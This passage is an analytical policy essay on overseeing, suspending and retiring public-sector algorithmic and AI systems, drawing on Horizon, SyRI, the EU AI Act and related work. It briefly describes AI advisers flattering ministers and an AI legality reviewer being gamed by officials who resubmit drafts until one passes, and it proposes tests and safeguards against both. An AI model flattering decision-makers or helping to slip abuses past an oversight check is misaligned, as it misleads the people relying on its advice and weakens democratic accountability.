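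Rules based on a product's effects leave fewer gaps than rules based on its purpose. The DSA requires very large services to consider harm to elections whatever the service is for, though this duty does not apply to smaller ones. US competition law applied to RealPage even though the company sold its product as pricing advice. In both cases, a regulator has to prove more than it would if the provider had declared its purpose. Purpose is therefore quite a good reason to check a product before its release, but it works badly as the only reason for checking at any stage.

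### Models that advise governments

A model that advises a minister can influence decisions for a whole country by influencing one person. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the usual checks on government are already weak when it uses AI. Contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, so they cannot see misuse, and legislatures often lack access or expertise. The article is mostly about the armed forces, intelligence and policing, but several of its proposals would also suit a model that drafts policy briefings.

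One proposal is to specify in writing how a model should behave in government, including what it must refuse to do. If the government publishes the specification, opponents and journalists can object to a rule before the model applies it. But as with X's recommender code, outsiders could not tell from the document whether the running system follows it. A rule such as "present the main arguments fairly" also gives little guidance until someone has tested it on real briefings.

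Forethought also wants tests for flattery and other failings, and thinks existing methods are insufficient. In a simple test for flattery, a model would assess 200 policies twice, once after being told that the minister supports the policy and once after being told that she opposes it. If it recommended 65% of the policies in the first case and 35% in the second, her opinion would have moved the advice by 30 percentage points. A test for partisanship would attribute the same policy to different parties. An AI adviser needs both tests because a model that flattered every minister equally would show no party bias but still be useless as an adviser.

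Passing such tests does not make advice correct. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a tool could mislead people without their noticing, especially on questions whose answers nobody can check. It also warns that an early tool could win undeserved trust and keep it by recommending itself. For organisations with good incentives but little money, the paper suggests publishing evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building rival ones.

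Oversight by other branches of government would help most when a minister misuses the model herself. Forethought proposes that US agencies log all their use of AI as official records, that software flag suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee, and that Congress's audit office get more capacity to examine national security uses. Legislators and judges would also need their own AI tools to keep up. This check may fail when one party controls both the legislature and the government, because legislators then have less reason to look hard. Officials may also avoid asking the model frank questions if a committee could read them the next day. Restricting the logs to a small committee at first, and releasing them more widely after some years, would reduce that problem.

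Buying AI systems from several suppliers protects the government against a company that favours one side or threatens to withdraw its service. Conflicting answers also show a minister that a question is open. But models from different companies can share biases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. A minister with three systems can also pick the answer she likes. Her office could prevent this by keeping all three answers on file.

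The logs seem the most valuable of these measures, because without them nobody can check whether a model followed its specification in a particular case or which answers a minister discarded. The flattery test is the easiest to start with, because a department can run it before buying a system and repeat it after each update.

### Reasons to use these systems, and limits on their use

The alternatives to these tools also have serious faults. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation on how the United States allocates donated kidneys. The consultation produced a system that doctors and patients widely praised, but it took 20 years. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, while public hearings favour people with time and confidence. Software can translate, summarise thousands of comments and help people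 express their views, at little extra cost per person. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland would use AI to support discussion among citizens but keep it out of formal decisions.

That boundary is sensible but hard to maintain. A summary of 10,000 comments doesn't decide anything, but it may be all the minister reads. A more practical limit would depend on whether people can recover from a mistake. A town could let a deliberation tool draft options for a park if residents can read the original comments and the council can reject the draft. But it could not repeat an election after discovering that a chatbot had misled voters. In elections, therefore, the best case is for tools whose method voters can inspect, such as StemWijzer. Campaigns that use persuasive chatbots should at least have to disclose whom they are working for.

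General chatbots need a different rule because they give political advice without having been built for it. Before a national election, a regulator could require every chatbot above a certain number of users to take something like the Dutch test, with voter profiles that match each party, and to publish how often it picked the matching party. The regulator would not need to prove anyone's intention. Providers might respond by refusing all political questions, as some already do with requests for voting advice, and voters would lose a source of explanations about pensions or housing. The test should therefore count a refusal to explain a party's policy as a failure, but not a refusal to say whom to vote for.

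## Changing, suspending and retiring a system in use

An operator can stop a chatbot from answering some questions on the same day it fails a pre-election test. Suspending a benefits office's scoring system after a failed test is harder, because thousands of claimants may be waiting for payments that nobody can process without it. A regulator can order the office to stop using the system, but the order would also hurt those claimants. The office's alternatives to the system largely determine whether a threat to suspend it is credible.

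### The price of a sudden stop

Suppose a regulator finds that the score wrongly delays 500 of the office's 10,000 claims each month, and that each delay costs a claimant £200 in late rent and borrowing. A replacement will take a year. Until then, extra clerks could do the work by hand for £50,000 a month without making these mistakes. If the office has kept no manual procedure, training them takes six months, and every payment in that time is late, at a cost of £50 each. If it has kept one, half of one month's payments are late.

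| Choice | Costs over the year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 500 delays × £200 × 12 months | £1.2 million |
| Stop without a fallback | 10,000 late payments × £50 × 6 months, plus £600,000 for clerks | £3.6 million |
| Stop with a maintained fallback | 5,000 late payments × £50 in one month, plus £600,000 for clerks | £850,000 |

Without a fallback, stopping costs three times as much as continuing, so the office has little reason to believe the threat to stop. With one, stopping is cheaper. The fallback also lowers the share of claims the score would have to delay wrongly to justify stopping, from more than 15% to about 3.5%.

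Keeping the fallback ready costs money too. If the office spends £10,000 a month on it and saves £350,000 in a crisis, it breaks even only if there is a crisis about once every three years. But the same clerks are also useful when the network fails or the supplier goes bankrupt, and a supplier has more reason to fix a fault quickly if it knows its customer can leave.

Adding up losses in this way treats many small ones as equal to a few very large ones. That may be tolerable for late payments, but not for wrongful imprisonment. When the harm is that serious, it is often better to ask whether the institution can end the harmful use and keep the rest of the system running.

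### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches, and the Post Office used the shortfalls Horizon displayed to decide which of them to pursue. This made Horizon a decision-support system, though it isn't AI. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. Many others covered supposed losses from their own savings.

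The public inquiry concluded in July 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The law made those errors hard to prove. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts have since presumed that a computer works unless there is evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could see the figures on their branch's screen, but Fujitsu held the records that might have revealed a bug. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption.

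A generally reliable system can still be dangerous as evidence. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce one account a week, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time, but it produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If another 100 branches a year have real thefts, about a third of the people accused are innocent. A court that presumes the computer is working relies on the 99.99% figure, when the relevant figure is the share of reported shortfalls that are real, which is about two-thirds.

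In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that these had caused shortfalls. The Post Office was still using versions of the software seven years later. It had tried to build its own replacement but abandoned the project in 2025. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that Fujitsu's contract was extended by a year because the replacement would not be ready by March 2025. The Post Office then extended the contract again, to 31 March 2027. The second extension cost £47 million, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*. A government spokesperson blamed past under-investment, "which can't be rectified overnight".

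The Post Office has now assigned the running of Horizon and its replacement to separate companies. The consultancy Accenture is to take over daily operations from Fujitsu, and the retail software company OneView Commerce is to supply the new tills. In June, the Post Office delayed the replacement contract for a third time (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). In August, OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had signed a £141 million contract and would introduce the tills in phases.

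According to a translation on the Arabic news site شبكة الطيف الإخبارية, the Post Office's chief technology officer told Computer Weekly that Fujitsu would leave eight to twelve months after the contracts were signed, and that Horizon would be gone by 2030. That would mean Fujitsu leaving in the spring or summer of 2027, around or after the end of its current extension, so it may well get another extension. If the 2030 date holds, Horizon will have stayed in use for about a decade after the High Court's ruling.

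Branches needed some kind of till to sell stamps and pay out pensions, which explains most of this delay but not the prosecutions. The Post Office could have stopped using Horizon's figures as proof of theft while every branch kept its tills. It would have lost a way of recovering money, but subpostmasters would have kept their livelihoods. When an institution can't switch off a system, a regulator should therefore list the system's uses separately and start by suspending those whose errors are hardest to reverse.

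### SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from several public bodies to flag people in chosen neighbourhoods who seemed more likely to commit benefit, tax or employment fraud. Civil society groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that the system was not transparent and verifiable enough, and declared that the rules authorising it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

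The SyRI claimants succeeded partly because they challenged the legislation, so they did not have to prove that the system had wrongly flagged anyone. A subpostmaster had to show that the software was wrong about one branch. The Dutch government's refusal to disclose the risk model also counted against it, because the court could not check how the system worked. In the Horizon prosecutions, missing information about the software hurt the defence instead.

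Stopping SyRI also caused almost no disruption, because agencies had used it in only a few projects and could still pay benefits and investigate fraud by other means. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a court would do if millions of payments depended on a system. A judge might declare such a system unlawful but give the government time to replace it, which would leave affected people exposed to it for longer.

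The judgment ended one legal basis for combining data, but it did not stop parliament from creating another. The government was still interested in combining data, and in 2024 parliament passed a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by opponents when it was a bill, that lets certain partnerships of public and private bodies pool and analyse data.

### Old systems under the AI Act

Legislators must decide how new rules will treat systems that institutions already use. Article 111 of the AI Act largely exempts these systems. For high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's age.

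Accounts of the cut-off date differ because the EU changed it from the original 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also moved the cut-off to the day those duties begin, in December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products. The wording is slightly imprecise because it refers to the start of Chapter III as a whole. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, shows that one part of that chapter has applied since August 2025. That part concerns the bodies that certify products, so the later dates are the sensible reading.

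Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply with the Act by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design never changes. Certain large EU databases have until the end of 2030. A benefits office that adopted a scoring system when the Act entered into force in August 2024 could therefore use it for six years before the high-risk duties applied. A private employer with an equally old hiring tool has no such deadline and might never have to meet those duties.

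The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to an introductory recital, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model went on the market or into service. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore sell identical copies to other private employers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. On the article's wording, those employers would have no duties under the Act either, so a rejected applicant might have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

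Postponing the rules has widened this exemption by giving providers of systems with listed purposes another 16 months to put exempt systems on the market, and makers of regulated products another two years. The exemption also gives a provider a reason to leave a flawed design alone, even when users need its faults fixed, because a significant improvement would bring the whole system under the Act.

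In its defence, the EU argues that the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were all late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. A provider that released a system in early 2027 would also have had to guess what the standards required. These are decent reasons to postpone the duties, but they do not justify a permanent exemption for private users. The law could have set a later deadline for their systems too, as it did for those used by public authorities.

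An older system loses its exemption if it undergoes a significant change, but the Act does not define that phrase. A recital to the original text treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An old system may never have had such an assessment, so there may be no list of planned changes to compare a later change with. People could then disagree about whether regular retraining is ordinary maintenance or a change that ends the exemption.

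### When the supplier makes the change

An institution may also have to change a system that has no known fault. Many tools rely on a language model that another company runs and can retire. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT about two weeks after announcing the change, though developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

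A replacement model can be as accurate as the old one and still invalidate earlier tests. Suppose a department tested the old model on 1,000 files and found 50 errors, and the new model also makes 50. If only 20 are the same, the new model gets 30 files wrong that the old one got right. Clerks who had learned to double-check claims from self-employed people, where the old model was weak, may now be checking the wrong group. Repeating the test at 12 minutes a file would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A small team could do this with two months' notice of the change, but with only two weeks' notice it would have to use the new model before testing it.

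The AI Act deals with part of this. As amended, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on what information, technical access and assistance the supplier will give. The agreement must let the provider meet its own duties. That is difficult if the model changes without warning, but the article sets no minimum notice period. If the supplier replaces the model, that could also count as a significant change of design, and a provider that had hoped to keep an old tool outside the Act might lose the exemption.

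A political decision can force a change even faster. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic, after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but some, including the Defense Department, had six months to phase the products out. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in late March. Agencies could not have foreseen the dispute by testing the models, because it was not about the quality of their answers. The six-month phase-out suggests that the government could not end every use at once, even when it wanted to move quickly.

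### Making a stop possible

Legal powers to stop a system are the most direct remedy. Under the AI Act, a *withdrawal* keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a *recall* takes it back from those who have it or disables it. Recall is therefore the relevant power once institutions depend on a system. National authorities can order corrective action, typically within 15 working days, and deployers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The amended Act gives the European Commission's AI Office similar powers over certain systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Office can make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

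None of these powers has been seriously tested against a high-risk system, because the main duties do not yet apply. An authority that uses them against a public service will face the problem shown in the earlier table. Fifteen working days is plenty of time to change a threshold, but too little to train clerks. An order would be easier to enforce if it distinguished between uses, for instance by banning automatic refusals at once and giving the office six months to replace the score.

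The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must identify alternatives, write transition plans, and test and review them. Their contracts must provide for an adequate transition period, during which the supplier continues the service. Regulators outside finance could copy these rules fairly easily. Testing is the weak point, because a bank can test its plan just by discussing it, without moving any customer data. For an AI system, a convincing test would run a sample of real cases through the alternative and compare the results with those of the current system.

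Contract terms on data return help an institution keep its records. The EU's Data Act requires many cloud services to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and take their data. The Act does not require providers to hand over trade secrets, so a benefits office could expect to recover its claims and past scores but not the model that produced the scores. The office could still decide new claims and answer appeals, but it could not reproduce an old score, so it needs to record the reasons for each decision at the time.

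Rehearsed manual operation has the most evidence, though mostly from emergencies. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems, and hospitals went back to paper. Care continued, but hospitals cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. An institution can learn many of the same things with less disruption by working without its system for one day a quarter. A day will expose missing forms and forgotten passwords, but not a backlog that builds up over weeks. The practice should include staff who joined after the institution adopted the system.

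An expiry date ends permission to use a system unless someone decides to renew it, but an institution with no alternative may have to renew. The Post Office extended Fujitsu's Horizon contract as it neared its end in 2025 and again in 2026, each time because it had no alternative. An expiry date works better if the institution decides early enough to act on the decision. If a replacement takes a year, the institution needs to decide at least a year before the permission runs out. It could also make renewal conditional on a recent rehearsal of the fallback.

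Shutting a system down in stages avoids the risk of removing it everywhere on one day. A benefits agency with 20 local offices could take the score away from one office each week, and pause if backlogs grew. If it chose the order at random, it could also compare offices that still had the score with those that did not, a comparison it may have missed when it introduced the system. The Post Office is introducing its new tills in stages, but OneView Commerce said in August that the detailed timetable was still being worked out. A staged shutdown suits faults that cause modest harm, but it is hard to defend if each extra week means more wrongful accusations.

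### What remains after shutdown

A system's effects can outlast its use. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the title phrase for the remnants of an AI system that continue to influence an institution after withdrawal, and sorts them into six kinds:

- legitimacy debris, when outsiders still distrust the institution;
- accountability debris, when nobody in particular is responsible for putting things right;
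- capability debris, when staff can no longer do the work competently without the system;
- data debris, when records still contain the system's classifications;
- procedural debris, when the workflow still assumes the system's outputs;
- equity debris, when identifiable people still suffer from past decisions.

The categories are useful because they call for different checks. A benefits office would look for data debris by searching its files for old risk flags. Suppose the withdrawn score marked 2,000 claimants as suspicious, and the office investigated them all. A new model that uses "previously investigated" as a warning sign would still rate them as suspicious, even if the investigations found nothing. Deleting the old model would not fix this, so the office would have to remove the flags from the data it uses for new decisions, while keeping a separate copy for people who want to appeal.

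Frimpong's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is strong evidence of long-lasting harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm the algorithm caused. Harsh rules that made parents repay whole sums over small mistakes caused much of it, and would have done so however the authority chose whom to check.

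The other example, an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's applications, provides no evidence of debris. Frimpong acknowledges that no public account shows how the tool affected later hiring, and takes this as a sign of how little companies reveal after they retire a system.

Horizon is still in use, but it provides better evidence on past decisions. An Act of Parliament overturned around 900 convictions in May 2024 but left those based on older software in place. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office decided to contest three appeals by users of two earlier systems, although its chairman had told MPs that such convictions should be overturned together. He said that, without new legislation, the Post Office had to follow the courts' rules. Other institutions'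 decisions can also need correcting. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing those cases.

Compensation has cost far more than replacing the software. UK taxpayers had funded over £1.5 billion in redress by May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*, about three times the £492 million that the Post Office budgeted for new systems and services. Fujitsu had paid nothing towards the redress. In the summer the government admitted that some claims might not be settled in 2026, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. A contract that made the supplier share such costs would give it a reason to report faults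 early, but might also make it fight harder to deny them.

To prevent such failures, Frimpong proposes a withdrawal protocol. An institution would define in advance what triggers a shutdown, preserve the system's outputs and decision logs, check its own data and workflows for remnants of the system, and keep a channel open for appeals. It would also name an officer responsible for the remaining risks. Preserving the logs is particularly valuable because the AI Act's minimum retention period is only six months, and someone might appeal against a conviction 20 years later.

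Frimpong recognises that the protocol requires an institution to collect evidence against itself, which few would do voluntarily, and proposes that large buyers or regulators make it mandatory, with some legal protection for people who report faults in good faith, as in aviation. That protection would need limits so that it encourages engineers to report bugs without shielding managers who conceal them. Nobody seems to have tried the full protocol yet.

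### When a later government inherits the system

Governments can also leave a working system to successors who want to use it differently. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that some of the safeguards that make AI accountable today could make it easier to abuse after an election. Courts and auditors want AI-assisted decisions to follow stable criteria and leave a record, but stable criteria also let insiders learn exactly what will pass review.

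Peterson's formal model divides government actions into those that are clearly permitted, clearly forbidden or legally contested. A review procedure marks each action as "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the *alignment surface*. One government sets up the procedure, and its successor inherits it. With some probability, the new government wants to weaken democratic checks. If it does, it could break the law openly, which good records make easy to detect, or look for contested actions that the procedure passes.

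A minister might want to refuse licences to firms that support the opposition. In an ordinary agency, she would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules in the same way, and one of them might talk to a journalist. If a language model reviews each refusal for legality, her staff can rewrite the justification until it passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 88%, and the file may show only the successful one.

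The model leads to what Peterson calls a codification dilemma. Better records and more standard criteria at first reduce abuse by deterring blatant violations. Once those are rare, further standardisation can increase the risk by making the boundary easier to learn. A later democratic government may also find it hard to dismantle the system, because its offices will depend on the workflow by then.

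This is a theoretical result, and Peterson accepts that any standard procedure can create a boundary that insiders learn. A government with a large majority could also change the law. The argument is most convincing for governments that want to appear lawful, and for systems that let officials try again without limit. Vaguer rules may not be the remedy, because they would also make honest decisions harder to check.

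A more direct safeguard is to restrict repeated attempts and make them visible. The review system could record every rejected draft, limit the number of attempts, and send a case to an independent reviewer after the third. A court or an opposition-led committee should be able to see the record, since a minister could otherwise order her own staff to ignore it. An expiry date would also help if renewal needed more than a simple majority in parliament. But a minority could then block renewal and so shut down a useful service, and the agency would again need a fallback that its staff had practised.
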